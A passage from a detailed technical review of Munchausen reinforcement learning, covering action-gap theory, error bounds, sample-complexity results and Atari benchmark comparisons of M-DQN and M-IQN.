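The lower temperature reduces the bias from regularisation. With τ = 0.03, 18 actions and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss falls from 8.7 for soft Q-learning to 0.87 for M-VI with α = 0.9. The lower temperature also makes it easier to guarantee that the best action has the highest value, which matters because M-DQN plays the highest-valued action most of the time. In Kozuno and colleagues' analysis, the final values are certain to rank the best action first if its true lead over the second-best exceeds γ(1−α)τ ln|A|/(1−γ), which is about 8.6 for soft Q-learning and 0.86 for M-VI.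 This is a worst-case guarantee, and the ranking will often be right for much smaller leads.

Soft Q-learning run at a temperature of 0.003 would have the same limit as M-VI with α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03. M-VI therefore differs from soft Q-learning in how it reaches that limit and in the values it stores, not in its low final temperature.

At α = 1 the policy approaches the optimum of the original problem, with no entropy bias, but the values do not converge. Each update lowers an action's value by roughly the amount by which it is truly worse than the best action, so after 1,000 updates an action that is worse by 0.1 has a value about 100 lower. This is harmless if the agent already ranks the best action highest. Kozuno and colleagues tested a case where it does not, using a chain of 11 states. Moving left is always best, but the largest reward is at the far left end, beyond states that each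 give a reward of −1. Early in training, moving right looked better. With α = 1, the agent still preferred moving right in much of the chain after 2,500 episodes of 100 actions each, because it had lowered the value of moving left so many times. It learned faster at α = 0.8.

Clipping the Munchausen term, as M-DQN does, changes the limit again. Iwaki (2025), in *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning*, proves that exact M-VI still converges with the clip. The smoothed value of each state ends between the optimal values at temperatures (1−α)τ and τ, so the clip may give up part of the reduction in temperature.

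### How much the action gap grows

An action gap is the difference in value between the best action and another action in the same state. The fixed-point equation gives its size immediately. Write the equation for two actions in one state and subtract. V(s) cancels, leaving

gap in q = (gap in q′) / (1−α)

At α = 0.9, M-VI therefore stores action gaps ten times as large as those of the regularised problem it solves. The table compares the members of the family, and its last column gives this multiplier.

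| Algorithm | α | τ | Policy in the limit | Gap multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 0 | → 0 | Unregularised optimum | 1 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0 | above 0 | Optimum at temperature τ | 1 |
| Advantage learning | between 0 and 1 | → 0 | Unregularised optimum | 1/(1−α) |
| M-VI and conservative value iteration | between 0 and 1 | above 0 | Optimum at temperature (1−α)τ | 1/(1−α) |
| Dynamic policy programming | 1 | above 0 | Unregularised optimum | no limit |

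Vieillard and colleagues state a different multiplier, (1+α)/(1−α), in their second theorem. Their proof begins correctly, with the limit of q_k equal to q′ + ατ ln π. It then substitutes ln π = q′/((1−α)τ) minus a term that is the same for every action. The coefficient of q′ should therefore be

1 + α/(1−α) = (1−α+α)/(1−α) = 1/(1−α)

but the next line of the proof has (1+α)/(1−α). The two expressions agree only at α = 0. At α = 0.9 the published multiplier is 19 instead of 10, and as α approaches 1 it becomes almost twice the correct value.

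The one-state example confirms the smaller number. The gap in q′ there is 1, the difference in reward, so the published theorem predicts a final gap of 19. But the recursion g_{k+1} = 1 + 0.9g_k converges to 10, where 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A gap of 19 would fall to 18.1 at the next update, so it can't be the limit.

Kozuno and colleagues had already proved the correct multiplier in 2017. They checked it on the 11-state chain, using a table of values, a perfect model of the environment and 100,000 updates, and the computed gaps matched the formula. Their proof also contradicts Vieillard and colleagues' claim that M-VI was the first gap-increasing scheme with a quantifiable increase.

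The November 2020 revision of the Munchausen paper still contains the mistaken factor. Two of the conference reviewers repeated it in their reports without comment. Iwaki derives a lower bound on the values that contains 1/(1−α), which agrees with the 2017 result, but doesn't present it as a correction. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm or the equivalence with an explicit KL penalty, but anyone who uses the theorem to predict the action gap at M-DQN's settings will expect a gap nearly twice the correct size.

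### Why a larger gap may help

An agent that picks the highest-valued action makes a mistake only when errors in its estimates reverse the order of two actions. If one action's value is 0.01 higher than the other's and the estimates are off by 0.05, either action is almost equally likely to rank first. Errors should reverse a larger lead less often.

Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the agent permanently to a bad state. They set the value of that state so that eating is worse than abstaining by a tiny amount, ε. An error of ε is enough to make eating look as good as abstaining. Eating once and abstaining ever after loses only ε, but an agent with the wrong estimate will eat every time it returns to the choice, which loses ε/(1−γ/2), or nearly 2ε at γ = 0.99. The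 ordinary Bellman equation therefore gives eating a higher value than the agent would get by always eating.

Their first remedy was an update that assumes the agent will repeat its action whenever the state repeats, which widens the gap in the example to the full ε/(1−γ/2). They tested it on a simulated bicycle, which the agent had to balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away, choosing an action every hundredth of a second. One wrong action has almost no effect in that time, so the true gaps are tiny. With a coarse grid of values, the modified update needed fewer iterations than ordinary value iteration to produce policies that balanced the bicycle and reached the goal. The same difficulty arises in video games, because a player can usually correct a bad joystick move at the next step.

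A wider action gap does not always help. Multiplying every value by ten, for example, would widen every gap tenfold but improve nothing, because it would also multiply the errors by ten. A reviewer of Vieillard and colleagues' paper made a similar point, writing that only the order of the actions matters and that the value of the gap theorem was therefore hard to judge.

Whether the wider gap protects against errors depends on how they build up in q, which is a weighted sum of past estimates. Once learning has settled, the true gap is the same in each estimate, so at α = 0.9 the gap in the sum is ten times as large. Independent errors grow less because they partly cancel. If each update adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the errors in the sum have a standard deviation of 1/√(1−α²), which is 2.3. Kozuno gives the equivalent figure for the average, in which the noise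 falls to 0.23 of its original size. If the network makes the same error at every update, however, the error also grows tenfold and the wider gap gives no protection.

The gap explanation and the KL explanation both describe the accumulation of past estimates, one through the values and the other through the policy, so they are not really rivals. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* attributes M-DQN's performance to the log-policy being equal to an advantage, whereas Vieillard and colleagues emphasise the KL penalty. With a softmax policy, no experiment can remove one and keep the other. The Tsallis paper could separate the advantage from the log-policy because the two differ for the policies it studies. It added the advantage directly, and its agents improved substantially on versions without that term.

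There is less evidence that the size of the gap itself matters. *A General Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the coefficient of the gap-increasing term random. Agents that used these updates consistently outperformed two fixed alternatives, and the paper attributes the improvement to a larger action gap. But a random coefficient changes more than the gap, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

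Widening the gap does harm when the agent ranks the best action too low, because the advantage term then lowers that action's value. Iwaki calculates that as τ goes to 0, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a single update of advantage learning could lower the best action's value by as much as 200. Clipping the term at −1 limits the drop to 1. In a small grid world, the clipped updates came closer to the optimum than plain M-VI early in training, when wrong rankings are most common.

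### The gap on Asterix

Vieillard and colleagues measured action gaps on the Atari game Asterix for M-DQN, advantage learning and DQN, all trained with the Adam optimiser. After training each agent on 200 million frames, they ran it for 10 games and recorded the difference between its two highest action values at every step. They averaged the 10 records and smoothed the result.

Advantage learning and M-DQN both had wider action gaps than DQN. Advantage learning had the widest gap but the lowest score, about 13,000 points, compared with 15,000 for DQN and 20,000 for M-DQN. This suggests that a wider gap is not enough to improve play.

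This is weak evidence against the gap explanation, because it comes from one game. Across all 60 games in the same study, advantage learning did better than DQN with Adam, so Asterix is an exception. The agents also visited different states, which makes their gaps hard to compare. The average gaps lay roughly between 0.05 and 0.40, so M-DQN's gap was probably less than ten times DQN's. This is to be expected, since the networks only approximate the exact update.

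Advantage learning may also have suffered from overestimation. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because it favours estimates with positive errors. Kozuno and colleagues showed this with a small problem in which one route leads to a state with 100 actions, each with a very noisy reward that averages −0.1. Value iteration and advantage learning both chose that route too often, while generalised value iteration, which softens the maximum, did not. But this can explain only part of the difference on Asterix, since M-DQN's temperature of 0.03 softens the maximum very little.

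Vieillard and colleagues suggest another explanation, from a 2019 paper by van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, who argue that having a similar gap across states matters more than its overall size. A network makes errors of roughly similar size in many states, so a policy is most likely to go wrong where the gap is smallest, however large it is elsewhere. On Asterix, advantage learning's gap fluctuated more than M-DQN's and followed DQN's less closely. A reviewer of Vieillard and colleagues' paper had pressed this point and asked them to add Log-DQN, the agent from the 2019 paper, to the measurement. The published comparison doesn't include it, and the reviewer still considered the analysis of the gap weak after reading their reply.

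Uniformity could explain why M-DQN beat advantage learning, but it is a weaker explanation for why M-DQN beat DQN. The theorem multiplies every gap by the same factor, so gaps of 0.01 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 1, and one is still ten times the other. If M-DQN's gaps are proportional to DQN's, they are no more uniform in relative terms. The clip, which advantage learning lacked, does even out large gaps, turning underlying gaps of 0.1 and 1 into about 1 and 1.9. But it takes effect only when the gap in q reaches about 1, well above the average gaps on Asterix, so it probably had little direct influence on the top two actions in that game.

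## What the error bounds prove, and for whom

Averaging past estimates improves a policy only if their errors partly cancel. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard and colleagues used this idea to derive two bounds on how much reward mirror descent value iteration can lose. M-VI produces the same policies, so the bounds apply to it too. A comparison with value iteration without a KL penalty shows what they add.

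### How errors build up in ordinary value iteration

Write ‖x‖ for the largest absolute value of x over all states and actions. Each pass of value iteration multiplies the existing error by at most γ and adds a new error ε_k, so after k passes

‖q∗ − q_k‖ ≤ γ^k ‖q∗ − q_0‖ + Σ_{j=1..k} γ^{k−j} ‖ε_j‖

The first term shrinks toward zero with more passes. If every new error has size ε, the sum approaches ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

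Acting on these values can multiply the error again. If each value is off by up to δ, the agent may overrate one action by δ and underrate the best action by δ, and so choose an action that is worse by up to 2δ. Repeating this mistake at every step can lead to a total loss of 2δ/(1−γ). With δ equal to ε/(1−γ), the loss can reach 2ε/(1−γ)², which is 20,000ε when γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is useless when ε is 0.01 or more.

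The errors also enter the sum without their signs, so an overestimate in one pass and an equal underestimate in the next both increase the bound.

### The bound for α = 1

For M-VI with α = 1, the softmax policy π_k satisfies

‖q∗ − q_{π_k}‖ ≤ (2/(1−γ)) ‖ (1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} ε_j ‖ + (4/(1−γ)²) (r_max + τ ln|A|)/k

Here q_{π_k} is the true action value of π_k, and r_max is the largest absolute reward. The left-hand side is the most the agent can lose, in the original reward, by following π_k instead of an optimal policy.

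The first term on the right averages the errors before taking their size, so errors of opposite sign cancel if they occur at the same state and action. An overestimate in one state can't offset an underestimate in another. If the errors are independent with mean zero, their average shrinks roughly as 1/√k and the policy approaches the optimum. The NeurIPS meta-review of Vieillard and colleagues' paper noted that standard approximate value iteration has no such guarantee. Even if the errors don't cancel at all, the term is at most 200ε at γ = 0.99, compared with 20,000ε before.

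The second term comes from starting with an uninformed policy. With r_max = 1, τ = 0.03, 18 actions and γ = 0.99, it is about 43,500/k, so it takes about 43,500 updates to fall below 1. The corresponding term for ordinary value iteration shrinks as γ^k and falls below 1 in about 1,000 updates. Averaging with equal weights is slow because the earliest estimates, which are usually the worst, always count as much as later ones.

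The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions, a uniform initial policy and a greedy step with no error. It also requires the ordinary value estimate, q_k − τ ln π_k, to stay within r_max/(1−γ), the largest value any policy could have. Vieillard and colleagues note that clipping the values can ensure this, and that a similar bound holds without this condition, but with the average error multiplied by 1/(1−γ)². The theorem assumes nothing about the errors being averaged, so it holds whether or not they cancel.

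### The bound for α below 1

M-DQN uses α = 0.9, which needs the other bound. This one replaces the plain average with a moving average that gives recent errors more weight:

E_j = (1−α) ( ε_j + α ε_{j−1} + α² ε_{j−2} + … )

Vieillard and colleagues state the result for each state and action separately. Taking the largest entry gives a simpler error term:

(2/(1−γ)) Σ_{j=1..k} γ^{k−j} ‖E_j‖

This is the error term of ordinary value iteration with E_j in place of ε_j. The bound therefore has a squared horizon factor again, since the sum can contribute another 1/(1−γ), and the improvement depends entirely on errors cancelling. Unlike a plain average, a moving average reduces independent errors only to a fixed fraction of their size, however long training lasts.

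In return, the start-up term shrinks much faster, at the rate of γ^k or α^k, whichever is slower. At M-DQN's settings that is γ^k, and the term falls below 1 after about 940 updates instead of 43,500. Averaging over a short window therefore slows the algorithm very little compared with ordinary value iteration.

This bound limits the loss in the problem with an entropy bonus of weight (1−α)τ. Converting it to the original reward adds at most the entropy bias, which is 0.87 for M-DQN with 18 actions.

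### Noise in the one-state example

The one-state example, with rewards of 1 and 0, shows how much averaging can help. Suppose each update measures the difference between the two rewards with fresh normal noise of standard deviation 2, and the agent then picks the action with the higher stored value.

With α = 0, the gap between the actions is the latest measurement, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so it is negative 31% of the time. With α = 1, the gap after k updates has mean k but a standard deviation of only 2√k, because independent noise partly cancels in the sum. After 16 updates, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 8, so the gap is negative only if the noise is more than two standard deviations below its mean. With α = 0.9, the gap settles at a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.6.

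| Updates | Wrong choice, α = 0 | Wrong choice, α = 0.9 | Wrong choice, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 31% | 16% | 16% |
| 16 | 31% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 31% | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| Long run | 31% | 1.5% | approaches 0 |

In the long run, the moving average at α = 0.9 is as accurate as a plain average of 19 measurements. More training doesn't improve it, because old measurements fade as fast as new ones arrive. The agent makes wrong choices less often than with α = 0, but each one tends to last longer because successive gaps share most of their noise.

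### When the errors do not cancel

Averaging can't remove an error that repeats. Suppose every update in the example also overrates the worse action by 1.5, which makes the average measured difference −0.5. With α = 0, the agent still picks the better action 40% of the time, because noise sometimes makes the measured difference positive. Averaging reduces that noise, so the figure falls to 14% with α = 0.9 and approaches zero with α = 1.

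The α = 1 bound also shows no advantage over ordinary value iteration when the error is the same at every pass. Ordinary value iteration then converges to the exact solution of a problem whose reward is r + ε, and its policy loses at most 2‖ε‖/(1−γ), which is the same as the α = 1 bound. The much larger loss of 2ε/(1−γ)² can arise only if the errors change from pass to pass, so only then can the KL penalty improve on it.

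Rare, large errors cause a different problem. Kitamura and colleagues simulated errors that were zero for 99 updates out of 100 and random between 0 and 100 for the other one. They ran mirror descent value iteration on random 5-by-5 mazes with several fixed KL weights. With small weights, the large errors kept disrupting the policy, so it never settled. Larger weights let it reach the optimum, but much more slowly, because they also slowed the updates that had no error.

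Their remedy, geometric value iteration, changes the KL weight at every update. If the weight at update k is τ_k, the new policy is proportional to π_k exp(q_k/τ_k), so a larger weight gives that estimate less influence. The error term in the bound becomes a weighted average:

(2/(1−γ)) ‖ Σ_j ε_j/τ_j ‖ / Σ_j (1/τ_j)

Kitamura and colleagues set the weight by the rule

τ_k = max( c₁‖ε_k‖, c₂τ_{k−1} )

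where c₁ is positive and c₂ is slightly below 1. The first option limits any single error's contribution to the sum ‖Σ ε_j/τ_j‖ to 1/c₁. The other makes the weight fall only gradually after a bad update, because another term in their bound grows when 1/τ_k changes abruptly.

With a neural network, ‖ε_k‖ is unknown, so the deep version estimates it from the largest difference between target and prediction in each training batch, smoothed over time. This estimate is rough because in a random environment a single target can be far from the prediction even when the prediction is exactly right. The method uses the Munchausen bonus to avoid storing past networks, and divides all values by the current KL weight so that a large weight doesn't produce huge numbers. Kitamura and colleagues removed the target network to make learning harder. Their agent still learned stably, while agents with a constant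 KL weight oscillated widely or failed to converge.

### Do the bounds cover deep networks?

Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge in *Leverage the Average* that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks. The main problem is the greedy step, which the proofs require to be exact. Agents with an explicit KL penalty usually only approximate that step, and the bounds don't account for the resulting errors.

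Vieillard and colleagues argue in the Munchausen paper, published the same year, that M-DQN avoids the obstacle because its greedy step is an exact softmax of the current target network's outputs. They define ε_{k+1} as the difference between the next target network and the exact M-VI update, and conclude that the bounds hold for M-DQN.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Vieillard and colleagues' paper found this "hard to believe". Even after reading the authors' reply, the reviewer thought it seemed contradictory that the analysis could apply to deep learning for only one of the two algorithms if both produce the same policies. The reviewer found the remark about the greedy step too brief to explain the difference.

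A condition of the equivalence theorem resolves the contradiction. The algorithms produce the same policies only if both carry out the greedy step exactly. With neural networks and a finite set of actions, M-VI can do this with little computation, but the explicit version must keep its old networks to do it. Vieillard and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for the softmax policy, but the bounds don't directly cover M-DQN's policy, which mostly plays the highest-valued action.

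Davey and colleagues cite a result by Zhan and colleagues (2023) that an inexact policy update can leave a permanent error even when the action values are perfect. M-DQN avoids this error because its greedy step is exact. All its errors enter through ε_k, where they may cancel.

The bounds hold for any sequence of errors, because ε_k is defined as the difference between the network's output and the exact update. They therefore can't show that M-DQN's errors are small. The network has to relearn the stored sum of past estimates at each update, so ε_k may now include some of the error that an explicit greedy step would have introduced. The bounds also depend on the worst error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never encountered.

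There is also little reason to expect the errors to be independent. Each network starts training from the previous one's weights and learns from nearly the same data. M-DQN's replay buffer holds a million transitions, and the agent replaces 8,000 of them between target-network updates, so only about a third of the buffer changes over the 44 updates that dominate the average at α = 0.9. Averaging over those updates may well cancel noise from the random choice of training batches, but it probably won't cancel an error caused by something missing from the buffer.

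Davey and colleagues found that errors can cancel in small environments where they could compute the true action values. They proved that errors still average when the KL penalty appears only in the greedy step and the evaluation step has just an entropy bonus. They also extended the analysis to policy iteration, which evaluates each policy fully before changing it. Zhan and colleagues had earlier found that policy iteration has the smallest error with no KL penalty, but their analysis counted every error at its worst-case size, which rules out cancellation.

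The convergence proof for StaQ, an algorithm that stores the last M networks, requires M to exceed a threshold that depends on γ and α. At γ = 0.99, the formula gives 151 networks for α = 0.9 and about 1,580 for α = 0.99. On the five MinAtar games, with 20 runs per game, 300 networks were enough for StaQ to match the full sum almost exactly. StaQ generally did better than agents that learned their action values in the same way but approximated the greedy step by gradient descent. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the exact greedy step matters in practice, though it covers only small games.

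There is still no proof that the errors of a deep network stay small. In *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces*, Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) study agents that learn approximate values while updating their policies by mirror descent. They assume that the values are linear in fixed features, and point out that deep networks lack convergence proofs even in supervised learning. With finitely many actions, the agent's value estimates stay bounded if it makes one sufficiently small value update per policy update. With continuous actions, the KL divergence from the reference policy can grow without limit. To rule this out for every discount factor, they let the number of value updates per policy update grow with the logarithm of training time.

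### How many samples are enough

Researchers can prove much more when the algorithm stores its values in a table and can query a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The algorithm can then draw fresh samples for every update, which gives the errors the independence they need to cancel. To find a policy within ε of the optimum, any algorithm needs on the order of NH³/ε² samples in the worst case, where N is the number of state-action pairs and H is 1/(1−γ).

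*KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* proves that mirror descent value iteration matches this limit, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, when ε is small enough. Plain Q-learning needs on the order of NH⁴/ε² samples just to find accurate values, which is 100 times the limit at γ = 0.99. Earlier methods that matched the limit without building a model of the environment used special variance-reduction steps, whereas mirror descent value iteration needs only the averaging it already does.

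The theorem's conditions are far from M-DQN's settings. To bound the final policy's error, it sets α = 1 − (1−γ)² and requires ε ≤ 1/H. At γ = 0.99, that means α = 0.9999 and a policy within 0.01 of the optimum, on a scale where values can reach 100. The algorithm makes about H² updates and draws about H/ε² samples per state-action pair at each update, ignoring logarithmic factors. A companion theorem uses α = γ, only about H updates and the looser condition ε ≤ 1/√H, but the agent must then store all its policies and play them from latest to earliest. It isn't clear whether these limits on ε come from the algorithm or only from the proof.

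The analysis also gives a reason to keep a small entropy bonus. Without the bonus (α = 1), the algorithm still matches the limit, but only for ε ≤ 1/H², or 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. The influence of its starting point fades so slowly that it needs more updates, which leaves fewer samples for each.

*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026) introduces a method that also handles problems where the regulariser is part of the objective. When the transition probabilities are known, the method needs about as many updates as ordinary value iteration. With a generative model and variance reduction, it needs on the order of NH³/ε² samples for any convex regulariser. For a strongly convex one, such as a KL penalty towards a fixed policy, Jia and Lan also prove a rate of NH⁵/ε, which is better only when ε is below roughly 1/H².

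Jia and Lan also considered what happens after training in a simulator. A policy can earn nearly the best possible reward there and still give almost no probability to an action it will need later. They prove that the divergence between their learned policy and the optimal one stays below a multiple of H, even if the simulator's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. With the KL divergence, the learned policy therefore keeps some probability on every action the optimal policy uses, so further training can still find it.

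Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra factor of H² from the faster rate. The method estimates the transition probabilities from samples, then solves the problem with a KL penalty of weight τ towards a fixed reference policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

NH³/(ε max(ε, τ)) + NH

samples, and Liu proves that no algorithm can do better except when the required accuracy is very loose. For H = 100, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is ten times fewer than the best previous guarantee, ignoring constants. The saving comes from the smoothness of the softmax policy. Once the errors in the action values are smaller than τ, the loss is proportional to their square, so halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter.

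The faster rate applies only if the goal is the regularised policy. If the penalty is just an aid to solving the original problem, τ must be small enough to keep its bias within ε, which means about ε/(H ln|A|) with a uniform reference policy. This is well below ε, so the sample requirement returns to NH³/ε², matching the 2022 result for mirror descent value iteration. In this setting, a KL penalty can help a simple algorithm reach the minimum sample requirement for the original problem, but it can't reduce that minimum.

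## Experiments on Atari games

The error bounds can't show how large a network's errors are or how well they cancel, so the case for the Munchausen agents depends largely on how well they play. Vieillard and colleagues tested M-DQN and M-IQN on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of emulated Atari 2600 games that researchers had used to compare agents since DQN. In 2020 the two agents' scores were among the best for agents without large-scale distributed training. Newer agents score several times higher, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about the Munchausen term.

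### The 2020 set-up

Each agent learned each of the 60 games separately, for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. An agent chooses an action every four frames, so a run contains 50 million decisions, or about 39 days of continuous play. M-DQN updates its target network every 8,000 decisions, which gives about 6,250 passes of M-VI, more than enough for the start-up term in the error bound to fade at α = 0.9. At α = 1 the term would still be about 7 at the end of the run, so a value below 1 suits training of this length.

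Vieillard and colleagues used sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the new one. This stops an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves. An episode ended when the game was over, not when the agent lost a life. Both choices make the benchmark harder than the version used for the original scores of DQN and its early successors, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. On Asterix, for example, one successor reached about 350,000 points under the old rules and 18,000 under the new ones.

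Vieillard and colleagues tuned the Munchausen settings (α = 0.9, τ = 0.03 and a clip at l₀ = −1) on a few games, then kept them for all 60 games and both agents. The temperature τ has the same units as the reward, so one value can suit every game only if the games have rewards on a similar scale. Atari agents usually ensure this by clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 during training.

The remaining settings came from Dopamine, an open-source library of reinforcement learning agents. The one important exception is that M-DQN trains with the Adam optimiser, whereas the published DQN uses RMSProp. Both optimisers adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients, but Adam also averages the gradients themselves.

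To combine results from games with different scoring systems, researchers rescale each score so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Five games had no published human score, so Vieillard and colleagues averaged scores that players had posted online.

### The scores

The comparison also included C51 and Rainbow. C51 estimates the distribution of the return by assigning probabilities to 51 fixed values. Rainbow combines C51 with other improvements to DQN, including prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large prediction errors more often, and multi-step targets, which add up several actual rewards before bootstrapping.

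| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human | Games above Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 | 3 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 | 11 |
| M-DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 | 21 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 | – |
| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 | 27 |
| M-IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 | 38 |

M-DQN beat DQN on 53 of the 60 games, and M-IQN beat IQN on 40. Vieillard and colleagues described M-DQN as the first agent to outperform C51 without learning a distribution of returns. Its mean score was only one percentage point higher than C51's, but it also had a higher median and beat C51 on 39 games.

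For each game, "Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" also reports the gain over the older agent as a percentage of that agent's margin over random play. The median gain was 45% for M-DQN over DQN but only 8.7% for M-IQN over IQN. M-IQN kept IQN's optimiser, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to how much the new target adds to an already strong agent. M-DQN's average gain was 725%, but this figure means little. On Asteroids, which had the largest gain, DQN barely outscored random play, so even a small improvement was a huge percentage of its margin.

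A few games also dominate the mean scores. On Demon Attack, M-IQN's best score during training was 68,825, against 15,433 for IQN and 1,971 for a human. On Up'n Down, it was 216,080, against 74,659 for IQN. Based on these best scores, the two games account for roughly 70 of the 122 percentage points of M-IQN's lead over IQN in the mean.

M-IQN also did clearly worse than IQN on some games. Its best score was about half of IQN's on Chopper Command, and on Private Eye it was 100, compared with 6,852 for IQN. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, M-IQN scored 0, while IQN and Rainbow both reached 500. With three seeds per game, such differences may depend on whether one run happened to find a reward.

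### What the ablation separates

M-DQN differs from the published DQN in its optimiser, its soft next-state value and its Munchausen term. A direct comparison cannot separate the effect of the Munchausen term from the effects of the other two changes, so Vieillard and colleagues also tested agents with only some of the changes. All of these agents used Adam.

Setting α to 0 removes the Munchausen term and gives Soft-DQN with a temperature of 0.03. This eliminates the KL penalty but also raises the entropy weight from 0.003 to 0.03, so either change could explain a lower score.

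Soft-DQN at a temperature of (1−α)τ, or 0.003, is the better comparison because it keeps M-DQN's entropy weight and removes only the KL penalty. The two agents have the same limit in theory, apart from the effect of the clip, so a difference in their scores should reflect how they learn and handle errors. M-DQN had higher mean and median scores than Soft-DQN at either temperature.

The per-game gains over the published DQN show how much each change contributed:

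| Agent | Change to DQN's target | Median gain over DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | none | 33.6% |
| Soft-DQN | entropy bonus | 26.8% |
| Advantage learning | advantage term with α = 0.9 | 44.6% |
| M-DQN | entropy bonus and Munchausen term | 45.0% |

The optimiser alone therefore produced about three quarters of M-DQN's typical gain. This share is rough because medians over games don't add up exactly, but the human-normalised scores are consistent with it. DQN with Adam was competitive with C51, whose median was 40 points above DQN's, compared with 53 points for M-DQN. Vieillard and colleagues say that DQN with Adam should be considered a better baseline than the original. They kept the original in their main comparison because other papers use it.

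The entropy bonus alone seems to have slightly reduced performance. Adding the Munchausen term as well raised the median gain by 18 points and put M-DQN 11 points ahead of plain DQN with Adam. The summary of per-game gains omits the temperature used for Soft-DQN, so it is unclear from the summary how much of the 18 points came from the KL penalty alone.

Advantage learning almost matched M-DQN on this measure, although M-DQN had higher mean and median human-normalised scores. Both agents carry earlier estimates forward, but only M-DQN replaces the maximum with a softmax. Carrying estimates forward therefore probably accounts for most of M-DQN's gain beyond the change of optimiser, and the softmax for a smaller part.

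### Greedy play and sampled play

Vieillard and colleagues compared the mostly greedy M-DQN with a version that sampled every move from its softmax policy. The sampling version learned nothing on Enduro, where its early play was almost uniformly random. In a game with nine actions, a value lead of 0.001 raises an action's probability only from 11.1% to 11.4% at τ = 0.03. A mostly greedy agent would repeat that action almost every time, and this repetition is enough to earn some reward in Enduro.

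On Seaquest, the sampling agent did better. Vieillard and colleagues suggest that once an agent has learned something about the values, sampling from a softmax is a more useful way to explore than making occasional random moves, because it favours actions that look promising. Over all 60 games, sampling gave a slightly higher median but improved results on fewer games, so they kept the mostly greedy agent. They propose adapting the temperature during training to improve the sampling agent.

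The comparison also matters for the theory, because the error bounds directly cover the softmax policy but not the greedy one. The two policies gave broadly similar results overall, which suggests that playing greedily did little harm on this benchmark. It could still do serious harm in an individual game, as it did in Enduro.

### The reviewers' objections

The NeurIPS reviewers gave Vieillard and colleagues' paper scores of 7, 7, 5 and 5. The meta-review recommended acceptance, partly on the grounds that simple ideas that bring large improvements tend to have the most impact. Even the reviewers who doubted the paper's novelty accepted that the agents played well, but several reviewers questioned the comparisons.

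One reviewer of Vieillard and colleagues' paper argued that M-DQN's temperature might not be the best one for Soft-DQN. The published paper states that 0.03 is close to the temperatures used for similar algorithms, and it includes the run at 0.003. But the settings were tuned for M-DQN on a few games, and not separately for Soft-DQN. The reviewer also noticed that the new results in the author response showed a smaller advantage than those in the submitted paper.

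A reviewer also disputed the claim that M-IQN set a new state of the art. FQF, a 2019 successor to IQN that also learns which quantiles of the return to estimate, had already outperformed both Rainbow and IQN, so beating those two agents was not enough. The published paper still claims the state of the art. It mentions that FQF could in principle use the Munchausen term, but doesn't compare M-IQN with FQF. The reviewer recorded a plan to add results for a Munchausen version of FQF, but the final paper doesn't include them.

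That plan also included a sensitivity analysis, because the method adds three hyperparameters and the paper reported results for only one set of values. The final version has no such analysis either, and says only that tuning on a few games led to a "working zone" for the parameters. Readers therefore can't tell how well other values, such as α = 0.8 or τ = 0.1, would have done.

Later researchers haven't always kept these values. In their experiments with Tsallis entropy on MinAtar, Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.01 and the entropy coefficient to 0.025. This coefficient is close to the original temperature, but α is 90 times smaller. Their agents use a different kind of policy and a modified bonus, so this choice is weak evidence about the best α for M-DQN. It suggests, though, that anyone who changes the form of the bonus should expect to retune α.

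### Did M-IQN really beat Rainbow?

The comparison used Dopamine's version of Rainbow, which has only three of the original's six additions to DQN: prioritised replay, multi-step targets and the return distribution from C51. It leaves out double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation; the dueling network, which estimates state values and advantages separately; and noisy layers for exploration. Vieillard and colleagues say that Dopamine kept the most important parts. The experiments in *Rainbow* (2017) support this, since removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets caused the largest drops in the median score, followed by removing the return distribution.

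Vieillard and colleagues also ran the agents on Asterix under conditions close to the original ones. The reduced Rainbow reached about 350,000 points, comparable to the published score of the full version, and M-IQN scored higher. This is a useful check on the implementation, though it covers only one game.

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for five games, scaled so that a human scores 1. Averaged over the middle of the range, the full Rainbow scores 3.58, M-IQN 1.45 and the reduced Rainbow 1.27. However, the full Rainbow's scores appear to be the original published ones, which came from a single run per game without sticky actions, so they can't show how it would have compared with M-IQN under the harder rules.

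The comparison with IQN may also be unfair, because M-IQN used three-step targets and the paper contradicts itself about whether IQN did. The passage introducing M-IQN and a later appendix say that IQN also used three steps, but the experimental details give one step. This matters because M-IQN did clearly better with three steps than with one. With one-step targets, M-IQN still narrowly beat Rainbow, which used three-step targets, so M-IQN's lead over Rainbow doesn't depend on the longer targets.

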